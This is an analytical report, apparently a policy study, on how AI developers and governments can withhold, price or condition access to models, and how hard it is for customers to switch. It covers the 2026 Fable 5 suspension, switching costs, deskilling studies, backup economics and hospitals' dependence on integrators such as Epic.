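No one appears to have published a measurement of what customers lost. The most detailed complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have shut them out even if Anthropic could have checked nationality. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case. A week after Legion sued, the government withdrew the controls the company was challenging.

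Legion also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days. Legion may have rebuilt its product around the model quickly or had early access, but a company seeking an urgent injunction also has good reason to describe its loss in the strongest terms.

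What a customer loses depends on the next best model it can use. Suppose a firm has 1,000 programmers whose time is worth £60 an hour. Its usual model saves each of them an hour a day, and the new one saves ten minutes more. The suspension covered 12 working days in Britain:

loss of the new model only = 1,000 × 10 minutes × £1 a minute × 12 = £120,000

loss of all models = 1,000 × 70 minutes × £1 a minute × 12 = £840,000

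These numbers are invented, and the second sum leaves out any work that stops completely, so it would be much too low for a clinic that could no longer produce its bills. In June, almost every customer was in the first position. We can therefore learn little from the episode about what would happen if a hospital lost a model it had relied on for two years.

Singapore's digital ministry took a similar view when a member of parliament asked how the country would secure access (MDDI, 2026). It said that the most advanced models matter for uses such as research and cybersecurity, which are a small share of demand, and that capable models were already available for most other work. It planned to spread its use across several providers.

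Britain was more alarmed. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two versions while it was evaluating them. In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had asked the business department to urgently assess what losing access to the most advanced models would cost. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), a summary by a company that sells AI governance software, says the economic part of the review was examining how much British firms would lose if they went even a few weeks without a new model that competitors elsewhere could use. A second part dealt with security, including whether foreign users of new models could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone fixed them. The department was due to finish within weeks. The government does not appear to have published a cost estimate.

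The June suspension can't provide that figure either, because American firms lost Fable 5 for just as long as British ones, so the British firms did not fall behind them. A cut-off that applied only to foreigners would harm their competitiveness more, and it would be easier to impose if developers could check nationality. Better identity checks would protect American customers from the next such order, but would also make it easier for the US government to issue one.

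### When developers decide for themselves

Developers have also withheld models on their own initiative. In June 2025, Windsurf, which made programming software, said it had received less than five days' notice before Anthropic cut off nearly all its direct capacity on several Claude models, though it had wanted to keep paying. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought some capacity from other suppliers and let users connect with their own Anthropic accounts. The OpenAI purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

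This refusal targeted one customer, for a reason unrelated to how that customer used the model. Because the customer was an integrator, the refusal also affected many programmers who had no dispute with Anthropic. A maker of hospital record software could be in the same position if a rival of its AI supplier tried to buy it, and the clinics using its "summarise" button would have no say in the decision.

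In September 2025, Anthropic barred customers that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it doesn't offer its services, wherever the customers themselves operate. The rule mainly affected Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic said Chinese law could force these companies to share data with the state, and that they could use its models to build competing ones. It did not accuse every affected customer of wrongdoing.

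Delaying access to a model is milder than refusing it, but a customer in a fast-moving business may find a delay almost as bad. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI in summer 2026 to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026), the restriction ended after 12 days, on 9 July.

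Developers also choose which customers get a model early, but it can be hard to tell whether the choice was the developer's or a government's. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved Glasswing partners only. It did not let the British institute test the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no reason. *Locked in*, an article from the British think tank IPPR, says that the US government had asked developers to hold new models back from the institute. If that request covered Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was carrying out US government policy. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release in the same month, so any such policy was not applied uniformly.

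When a developer retires a model, every customer loses access to it. In 2025, Anthropic promised business customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a model. That is enough time to replace an optional tool, but very little for a hospital that must repeat its safety checks on the new model. Customers sometimes get a model back by complaining. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

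A developer can also set conditions on how customers use its model. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment, medicine and essential government services without human review. A bank that obeys this rule delegates less to the model, so anyone trying to steer the bank's decisions through the model would have less influence. But a private company has also set a rule about lending decisions in many countries at once, and it can relax or tighten that rule without asking a legislature. The rule is useful, though it is unclear whether OpenAI could detect most violations.

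A developer can effectively refuse access by setting a high enough price. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. This was ordinary rationing, since the terms were the same for every customer on the same kind of plan. If a hospital criticised a developer and the developer then charged it ten times as much as neighbouring hospitals, that would be closer to withholding access.

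### Whether a customer would give in

Few of these episodes involved a demand. Anthropic did not tell Windsurf to do something and offer to restore its access in return, as far as anyone has reported. To use withholding as a means of influence, a developer has to make a threat that the customer believes. A customer that cares only about cost should give in if:

D < p × L

D is what the customer would lose by meeting the demand, L is what it would lose if the developer cut off its access, and p is the chance that the developer would do so.

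Suppose a developer threatens to cut off a hospital group's model unless the group gives it access to patient data. A cutoff would cost the group $40 million while it replaced the model, and giving access would cost it $5 million in legal risk and lost trust. The group should give in if it thinks the chance that the developer would carry out the threat is above 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. If it kept a second model ready and would lose only $4 million from a cutoff, it should refuse even if it were certain that the developer would carry out the threat.

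Cutting off the group would cost the developer money. If the group brings in $1.5 million a year in profit, losing that hardly matters to a company of OpenAI's size, but the reaction of other customers matters much more. If other hospitals bring in $200 million a year in profit and 5% of that business leaves because of the cut-off, the developer loses another $10 million a year. The group knows this too, and can reasonably guess that p is low. A developer that made its threats privately would run less risk, although it would have to rely on the threatened customer to keep quiet.

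A developer can more easily carry out a threat to cut off a customer when it is short of computing power, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else and so loses little. Kaplan mentioned such a shortage when he explained the Windsurf decision. A principled or legal reason also makes the threat easier to carry out, because other customers are then less likely to think they will be cut off too. In September 2025, an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that excluding Chinese-owned firms would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had recently put its annualised revenue at more than $5 billion, so it accepted a loss of a few per cent.

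A developer would find it much harder to threaten the few businesses that bring in most of its revenue. It could afford to lose a community hospital as a customer, but would gain very little by threatening one. It would gain more by threatening a health ministry, but the ministry could respond with new laws.

Governments are less constrained than developers in cutting off access, because most of the lost revenue isn't theirs. In June, for example, the lost sales were Anthropic's, not the Commerce Department's. This makes a government's threat to withhold a model more believable than a developer's. A foreign hospital that depends on a few American companies is therefore also exposed to the American government, and that part of the risk can remain even if the companies have no wish to use their power. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for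 the UK* (2026) describes a white paper which argues that Britain should rethink how it uses foreign models in critical infrastructure, partly because the American government has shown that it can withdraw them.

### What developers see and keep

Developers' servers process whatever customers send, but contracts limit how the companies may use it. Under their standard 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train models on business customers' text unless the customer agreed. They generally deleted it within 30 days, although Anthropic could keep text that its safety filters had flagged for up to two years. Some customers could arrange for the companies to store almost nothing. People with personal accounts had less protection, since both companies could use their conversations for training unless they opted out.

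How much a developer can see also depends on how the customer reaches the model. In its documentation for Bedrock, Amazon told customers in 2025 that the models' developers had no access to their prompts or the answers. When a clinic used a model through Bedrock, the developer saw less, but the clinic was relying on Amazon's promise as well as the promise of the company that made its software.

With Fable 5, Anthropic made 30 days of data retention compulsory. The company said it needed the records to study attempts to get around its safeguards, and admitted that the change had a real downside with customers. The reason is a good one, because an attack spread over many requests can be impossible to spot in any one of them. Still, a hospital that had insisted that its data not be stored now had to accept storage or go without the newest model. Anthropic could impose this condition because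 it controlled access to the model, and the condition let the company see more of how customers used it.

Anyone who can compel the developer to hand over data can also get the text it stores. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright suit. The order, which stayed in force for about four months, also covered text from many businesses that used OpenAI's models directly, except those with zero-storage agreements. US law also lets investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad, so they could demand a German hospital's data from an American developer even if it were stored in Frankfurt. This is close to what Farrell and Newman described, in which a state gathers information through a hub that a company operates.

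Developers publish some of what they learn. For its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic used its own models to classify a million records of business use. In 77% of them, the customer had given the model a task to complete rather than working through it with the model. The figure for the company's chatbot was about half. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, from the same month, covers personal accounts only. Both companies used automated classifiers so that staff did not have to read the conversations.

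These reports are valuable to outsiders, who have few other ways to find out what people do with AI. They also show how much a developer can learn without breaking a promise not to train on customers' text. Anthropic could see which business tasks were common and how often customers automated them. Even a developer that stored no text would know from its billing records which customers were growing fastest and what hours they worked.

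A developer sees only part of how its customers use the model. It sees the loan recommendation the model gives a bank, but usually not whether the bank followed it or whether the borrower repaid. It also can't see a customer's contracts with other developers, so a fall in requests could mean that business is slow or that the customer is gradually leaving. This makes steering and threats harder to plan, because the developer doesn't know how much the customer relies on the model's answers. If an agent also carries out the decision, the developer can see some of what happens next, because its own machines process it.

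### Competing with customers

Software companies often worry that an AI developer will watch what they build on its model and then sell its own version. Programming is the usual example. Cursor and Windsurf sold coding software that ran largely on Claude, and in February 2025 Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code. Menlo Ventures estimates that AI developers' own coding agents now bring in more than twice as much revenue as the rest of the coding market.

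A developer could find ideas for competing products by reading customers' text, which would probably break its promises to them. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this with business customers. A developer could instead use totals, such as a steep rise in requests to fix software, and many contracts would allow that. It could also use no customer data at all. GitHub's Copilot was already selling by 2022, which showed that programmers would pay for AI help, and AI developers employ many programmers who know what tools they would like. Releasing a programming tool is therefore weak evidence that a developer used its customers' data. It would be more suspicious if a developer suddenly released an excellent tool for an obscure insurance form after one small customer had built a business around that form.

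In 2020, the European Commission made a similar accusation against Amazon, saying in a preliminary finding that its retail business had used non-public data about independent sellers on its marketplace to decide what to sell and at what price. Amazon disputed this, but in 2022 it made binding commitments to stop using such data to compete with the sellers. Investigators could examine Amazon's internal systems to see who had used the data, but AI customers cannot do this with a developer's systems. A developer's promise not to train on customers' data also does not cover using that data to plan products.

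The standard contracts are also one-sided. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited customers from using its services to build competing products or train competing models, but left Anthropic free to enter its customers' markets. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under this rule, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. Read broadly, such a clause could cover a software maker that trains a small model to sort referrals so it can stop buying a large one.

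Engineers whom the developer sends to work with a customer may learn more about its operations than any log could record. An engineer who spends a year inside a bank finds out which exceptions the loan officers make, where the official procedure fails and what the bank would pay to fix it. A contract can forbid the engineer from copying files, but the engineer will remember how lending works. The bank may still benefit overall, since its advantage might lie in its customers and capital. The company that used to sell it lending software is at greater risk, because the developer can now sell lending tools to other banks too.

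## How hard it is for customers to leave

A developer that slants a bank's loan recommendations keeps its influence only until the bank replaces the model. A developer's threat to cut off a hospital is weak if the hospital can have another model running by the afternoon. Economists use the term *switching cost* for what a customer loses by changing supplier. With AI models, this can range from a few minutes of typing to most of a year's work, depending mainly on what the customer has built around the model.

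### What a customer has to redo

Verint, an American maker of customer-service software, recently had to replace the model in its question-answering system because that model, Claude 3 Haiku, was nearing retirement. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly by helping call-centre staff while they deal with customers. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that Verint faces such a change about every 12 months, in every product that uses the retiring model.

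Eleven candidates to replace Verint's old model passed the company's internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Verint then ruled out two open-weight models from OpenAI because they could not reliably produce answers in the format its software reads. Staff tested the others on several hundred questions and marked a sample of the answers by hand to check how reliable the automatic marking was. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but Verint could not get it in every region. For most of the work, the company chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It was cheaper than the old model and more often correct, and Verint only had to add some examples of the right format to the old prompt.

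*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that another software company, Tursio, took a couple of months to change models the first time. A prepared set of tests and a guide to rewriting prompts cut that to a couple of weeks.

In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim (2026) measured how much programming it took to replace retired models across thousands of projects. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and matched 5,139 code changes to official model retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The median change added 6 lines of code for programs that only send prompts, 63 for agents, 155 for programs that look things up in a store of documents, and 693 for the few programs built on a custom-trained model. Switching to another developer probably takes more programming than this, because most of these programs moved to a newer model from the same company. Line counts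 also leave out testing and approval, which may take a hospital or a bank longer than the programming.

Most of the costs grow when a customer moves from chat to agents:

| Part of the cost | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and workflows | Often reusable | Staff must also check every connection to other software |
| Safety tests and approvals | A sample of answers | Whole sequences of actions, including failures halfway |
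| Data and custom training | Chat histories | Stored memory, document indexes, any custom training |
| Contract terms | Often a monthly subscription | Larger bills, so more often a commitment to spend |
| Retraining staff | A new screen | New errors to watch for |
| Quality gap | Slightly worse answers | Errors build up from step to step |

The quality gap grows fastest. Suppose the best model gets 99% of steps right and the next-best gets 97%. The customer would hardly notice the difference on a single question. But if an agent's task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the best model finishes 82% of tasks (0.99²⁰) and the next-best only 54% (0.97²⁰). Agents that catch their own mistakes would narrow this gap.

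Developers also use different formats for instructing a model to operate other software. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a shared standard called MCP has made the connections between models and other software easier to move. But memory and document stores that a developer hosts for its customers are harder to move.

### Signs that customers can leave

A developer's share of spending can fall without any customer leaving, if the market grows faster than the developer's sales. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of spending on hosted models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, and that total business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in the same year. If spending on hosted models grew as fast, Google's sales of them rose about 2.3-fold (5.4 × 9 ÷ 21). New work clearly goes to whichever developer is ahead, but these figures are weaker evidence about whether customers can move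 existing work.

The number of companies that use several developers is better evidence. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 81% of large companies used at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. JPMorgan built an AI portal for more than 200,000 employees so that it could move between outside models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) quotes the bank's chief data and analytics officer, who wants "not to be beholden to any one model provider". Most individuals surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also used several services. Only 17.6% of the 237 chat users, who were fairly technical, used just one.

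Still, many of these companies have added a developer without leaving their existing one. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, only 11% of teams changed provider in a year. A second contract makes it easier to leave the first developer only if the second developer's model can do the same work, but many companies use each developer for different work.

Falling prices suggest strong competition. Kharazian reported that the average price per token (a word or part of a word) fell 21% in a single month of late 2026. Customers moving to cheaper models could explain part of the fall, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the most advanced models' share of spending rose slightly that month. Customers who can't leave also benefit from lower prices, as long as developers charge them the same as new customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that open-weight models limit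 what other developers can charge even if few customers switch to them.

But competition on price does little to prevent steering. A bank might pay a fifth less for its loan recommendations and still need months to replace the model that writes them. Cheaper rivals do not necessarily attract customers either. *State of AI* (2026) examined use of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models, and found that overall demand responds little to price. Many customers pay more for quality and reliability.

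### Signs that leaving is getting harder

Few customers leave a developer when it retires a model they use, even though they have to change something anyway. Among the changes in Kim's data that named a new model, only 8% switched to a different developer, and another 16% added a second developer alongside the first. Customers whose programs had broken were no more likely to leave. Some customers may have stayed because they liked the developer's newer model, so staying does not prove they were stuck.

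Most of them also moved late, after the old model had shut down. Kim estimates that 82% of the changes were late and that the median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Some of these programs may not have been in active use, since only 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs to a working product. Longer notice made a large difference. About 89% of changes away from Anthropic's models were late, after notices of 60 to 114 days, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services. A developer therefore has some control, through the notice it gives, over how hard it is for its customers to move.

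Wang and colleagues say that switching costs are rising. They point to customers who still use older OpenAI models because they adopted them early and find them good enough. But their survey also found large companies moving from custom training towards prompts, which should make leaving easier.

Agent platforms, the developers' tools for coordinating agents, may make leaving harder. They control what runs when and what each agent is allowed to access. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that in VentureBeat's survey for August 2026, 52 of the 75 firms that used OpenAI's tools (69%) made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's (38%). To leave, a firm that coordinates its agents through a developer's platform may have to rebuild its coordination system as well as replace the model.

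The samples are small and the firms chose to take part. Sampling error alone is roughly 10 percentage points either way for OpenAI and 14 for Anthropic. The most popular main platform was Microsoft's in the spring, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August. Marshall attributes these changes to differences in who answered, so the surveys can't show whether firms switched platforms or stayed. They do show that some buyers are worried. When asked about letting a model developer control their agents, 28% named inflexibility across models and tools as their main concern, and 16% named lock-in.

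The US Defense Department's break with Anthropic is one of the few public cases of a very large organisation leaving a developer. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to lift some of its limits on military use. It planned to remove Claude by the end of August but finished only around the start of October, because Claude was part of several systems, including a data platform run by the software company Palantir (정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of a BBC report). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the move as fast-tracked. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) says nobody has explained the delay of more than a month.

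Leaving took the department about eight months, even though it had money, a strong wish to leave and other developers eager for the work. Approvals for classified systems are unusually slow, so an ordinary company could probably leave faster. A regional hospital might not, because it has far fewer engineers.

### Open-weight models as a way out

More customers are using open-weight models, which free them from a developer's later changes. By Menlo Ventures' estimate, the 19% of usage that these models now have was up from 11% a year earlier, though their share of spending is still only 4%. If both shares describe the same market, a unit of use costs less than a fifth as much with an open-weight model:

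(4 ÷ 19) ÷ (96 ÷ 81) ≈ 0.18

The small share of spending therefore partly reflects low prices, which raises the question of why customers pay more than five times as much for the other 81% of their use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites similar figures from OpenRouter for mid-2025. Closed models, whose weights the developers keep to themselves, handled about 80% of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached roughly 90% of their performance. The paper attributes this to reliability, integration and the wish to avoid the cost of moving. On OpenRouter, however, a programmer can often change models by editing a name, so the cost of moving is probably the least important of these reasons there. Many users seem to think the extra performance is worth the higher price.

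The hardware a customer needs to run its own copy of a model depends on the model's size. A model with 32 billion weights, such as the one Verint chose, needs about 64 gigabytes of memory if each weight takes two bytes, which fits on one large AI chip. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, or at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. The customer also needs spare machines in case some fail and staff who can fix the system at night, and it has to test each newer version. In Wang and colleagues' survey, more than a third of large companies preferred closed models, citing fast improvement, a shortage of in-house AI staff and data security.

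How much the capability gap matters depends on the task. Verint's new model was correct an estimated 6 to 10 percentage points more often than the one it replaced, because the earlier model was old and small. A clinic that wants summaries might do equally well by switching, but a company whose agents carry out long tasks with the newest closed model could lose a lot, for the reason shown in the 20-step example. Customers can therefore switch to open-weight models for much routine work, but less easily for the most demanding work.

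### When staff can no longer do the work

An organisation can also leave a developer by giving the work back to its staff, if they still know how to do it. Some researchers worry about *deskilling*, in which people lose a skill because a machine does the work for them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians feared this.

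The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It is a specialised image detector, unlike the general-purpose models that OpenAI or Anthropic sell. For a trial, the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the colonoscopies done without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

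In the three months before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still lower than the rate before they had it.

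The study did not assign patients at random to the periods before and after, so something else may have changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, which could have affected which patients were examined and how carefully doctors looked. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as we would expect if their early results had been partly luck. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the average number found per examination barely changed.

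van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, suggested that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over one part. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need without AI. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In reply, three of the study's researchers said that they had designed it to generate hypotheses and had not meant it to settle the question.

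A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar system. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before they had AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after they lost it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

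This trial is closer to what a hospital would face if it lost its supplier, because the AI was removed entirely in the last phase, while doctors in Poland still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once the AI is removed. But their confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies also measured different growths.

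Other evidence is mostly reassuring but weak. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but the doctors were also gaining experience over those years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

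All of these studies follow individual doctors, but an organisation can lose a skill even if nobody forgets it. If a fifth of a billing office's staff leave each year and their replacements have only done the work with the model, after five years only about a third of the staff (0.8⁵) will have done it without the model. The written procedure may also be gone by then.

### What a tested backup is worth

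Suppose two insurers each use an agent that processes 600 claims an hour. Their staff could process 100 an hour by hand. Both lose access to the model for good on the same morning. The number of claims delayed is:

claims delayed = hours to substitute × (claims per hour with the model − claims per hour by hand)

One insurer tests a second developer's model every month and can switch to it in two hours. The other has to choose a model, adapt its workflows, test them and get approval. I assume this takes six weeks, or 300 working hours, which is between Tursio's two figures. Each delayed claim costs £4 in overtime and complaints.

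| | Tested backup | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to substitute | 2 | 300 |
| Claims delayed per hour | 500 | 500 |
| Claims delayed in total | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| Loss | £4,000 | £600,000 |

If the second insurer's staff had lost practice and could process only 20 claims an hour, it would delay 174,000 claims. The backup matters much less in a short outage. If the model came back after five hours, the second insurer would wait, delay 2,500 claims and lose £10,000.

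If the backup costs £60,000 a year to maintain, it pays for itself only if the chance of a permanent cut-off is above about 10% a year (60,000 ÷ 596,000). An insurer could sensibly decide that the risk is lower and go without a backup. But the £4 does not include the harm the delay does to customers waiting for money to repair a roof, so many companies may have less protection than their customers would want.

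The testing matters as much as the second contract. In Kim's data, about 3% of the changes were in programs that already used a layer designed to make models interchangeable, and these changes were late about as often as the others. Some programs also kept running with no sign that anything had failed. After one lost its model, its error-handling code labelled every dog a golden retriever. An insurer whose software failed in a similar way might approve or reject every claim for days before anyone noticed.

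A backup from another developer can fail at the same time if both models run in the same cloud. Buying both there is convenient, because the customer has one contract and one set of security approvals. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day. Suppose each developer's own faults make its model unavailable 0.5% of the time, while cloud faults make everything in that cloud unavailable 0.2% of the time. If the faults are independent, the insurer would be without both models for:

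same cloud: 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.005² ≈ 0.2% of the time, or about 18 hours a year

separate clouds: (1 − 0.998 × 0.995)² ≈ 0.005% of the time, or about 26 minutes a year

A copy of an open-weight model on the insurer's own machines would probably help against a government order to every American developer, but using separate clouds would not.

Even a backup that works in every monthly test may be overloaded when everyone needs it. Customers tend to move all at once after a firm deadline. In the week after some of Anthropic's model retirements, Kim counted 25 times as many repairs as in a typical earlier week. Suppose three developers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all requests, and each has room for a fifth more than it normally handles. If the largest fails, its customers' requests make up 50% of the total, but the other two developers have room for only another 10%. Four in five of those requests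 would get no answer, unless the two developers turned away some of their existing customers instead.

An insurer that pays for reserved capacity would be among those served, but someone would have to pay for machines that stand idle for most of the year. If all of the largest developer's customers reserved enough for their normal work, the other two developers would need capacity for twice their normal load.

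## Hospitals

The second premise is that essential institutions delegate decisions to general-purpose models. Most American hospitals have at least installed such models. In a 2025 national survey of 2,203 hospitals, 77% used generative AI, meaning models that write text and tools built on them (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). A year earlier, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, reported 31.5%, but they counted only AI integrated with a hospital's record software. The comparable figure for 2025 was 61%.

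A hospital counts as a user even if only one department has the tool. To test the premise, we need to know what the models do there and whether anyone checks their output.

### What the models do

The percentages below are from Richwine and colleagues' survey. The other columns describe typical arrangements, which vary between hospitals.

| Use | Share of hospitals | Who checks the output | What a small change could alter |
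|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes drafted from a recording | 73% | The clinician, who signs each note | How serious a symptom sounds |
| Record summaries for nursing handoffs | 33% | The reader, who rarely rereads the whole record | Which facts the next shift knows |
| Messages to patients | 42% | The clinician who sends them | Whether a patient comes in or waits |
| Billing codes suggested from the record | 45% | Mostly billing staff | What the hospital charges |
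| Requests for insurers' approval | 30% | Staff, sometimes a clinician | Whether the insurer pays for a scan |
| Risk scores and alerts for inpatients | 70% | A clinician, but only when an alert appears | Whom staff see first |

The last row mostly covers older predictive models, which calculate a patient's risk of something like sepsis or a fall. Specialists build these for one purpose, so their use is weak evidence about the power of OpenAI or Google, but it does show how hospitals treat a computer's advice.

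Epic, the largest American maker of hospital record software, makes an assistant for clinicians, called Art. In *Epic Ambient AI Charting Released and More Updates on Epic’s AI Solutions* (2026), Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, says that Art drafts notes and suggests orders from the conversation between doctor and patient. By February 2026, clinicians were using Art's record summaries more than 16 million times a month.

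These tools may do a lot of good. Miller says that at The Christ Hospital in Ohio, Art picked out follow-up recommendations from X-ray reports, which led to earlier detection of more than 100 lung cancers. The hospital finds 69% of its lung cancers early, compared with 46% nationally, but this comparison doesn't include the hospital's rate before it had Art.

### The company between the developer and the doctor

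Epic is a very large integrator, with 43.7% of the American market for acute-care hospitals' record software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Everson and colleagues found that 52.3% of hospitals used Epic in 2024, 19.9% used Oracle and 15.8% used Meditech. Those shares give an HHI of about 3,430, so the market for record software is almost as concentrated as the market for models.

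Many hospitals get AI from sources other than their record-software company. Among hospitals using generative AI, 61% had tools from their record-software company and 85% had tools from another source. The source varies by task. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% got it solely from their record-software company, while 83% of those with a chatbot for patients got it solely from other sources.

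It is hard to find out which developer's model is behind a given feature. Epic says on its website that it uses "state-of-the-art language models, like GPT-4", and Microsoft has described Epic features that run on its Azure OpenAI Service. HealthLeaders reports that Epic developed its visit-note tool with Microsoft. Elation Health, one of Epic's smaller rivals, uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise records, according to the trade-site article *OpenAI Just Put ChatGPT Inside Epic* (State of AI, 2026). Epic's staff also use Claude, but that doesn't mean Claude writes anything for doctors. Fierce Healthcare reported at length on Epic's August 2026 conference but named no outside model behind Art.

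The integrator can choose which model and version a hospital uses. When Stanford's hospitals tried AI-drafted replies to patients in 2023, Epic picked GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the messages, because it was cheap, and GPT-4 to write the drafts. Since January 2025, US rules have required makers of certified record software to give hospitals details of the decision-support AI they supply, such as its intended use and test results. The health department proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025. A hospital may therefore have to rely on its contract to find out that its supplier has changed models.

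Hospitals have more say over which features they use. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) describes a hospital in Savannah, Georgia, that is introducing Epic's tools gradually under clinical oversight. But *Redesign Health Study* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 71% of the 112 health-system executives surveyed described their approach to buying AI as "Epic-first". Redesign Health, which ran the survey, creates health start-ups that compete with Epic.

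### Whether Epic or the developer has the power

State of AI argues that every developer needs Epic, while Epic needs no particular developer. Epic holds the records, provides the screen that doctors look at and has the contract with the hospital. In Emerson's terms, a developer depends on Epic to reach roughly half of American hospitals, but Epic depends less on the developer because it can get a model elsewhere.

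This makes it hard for a developer to threaten hospitals through Epic. If the developer cut Epic off, Epic could move all its customers to a rival's model. That would still be a lot of work, because Epic offers about 120 AI features and would have to retest each one that used the old model. Epic is also training its own model, Curiosity, on patient records and plans to release it in March 2027. Curiosity predicts events such as readmissions and strokes, so it would not obviously replace a model that writes notes.

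Either company could steer, but Epic could do it more precisely because its software also records what happens next, such as whether the doctor kept the draft and which drug the patient got. Epic is also best placed to catch a developer that steers, because it could compare results across hundreds of hospitals. For now, the integrator seems to have more power over American hospitals than the developer.

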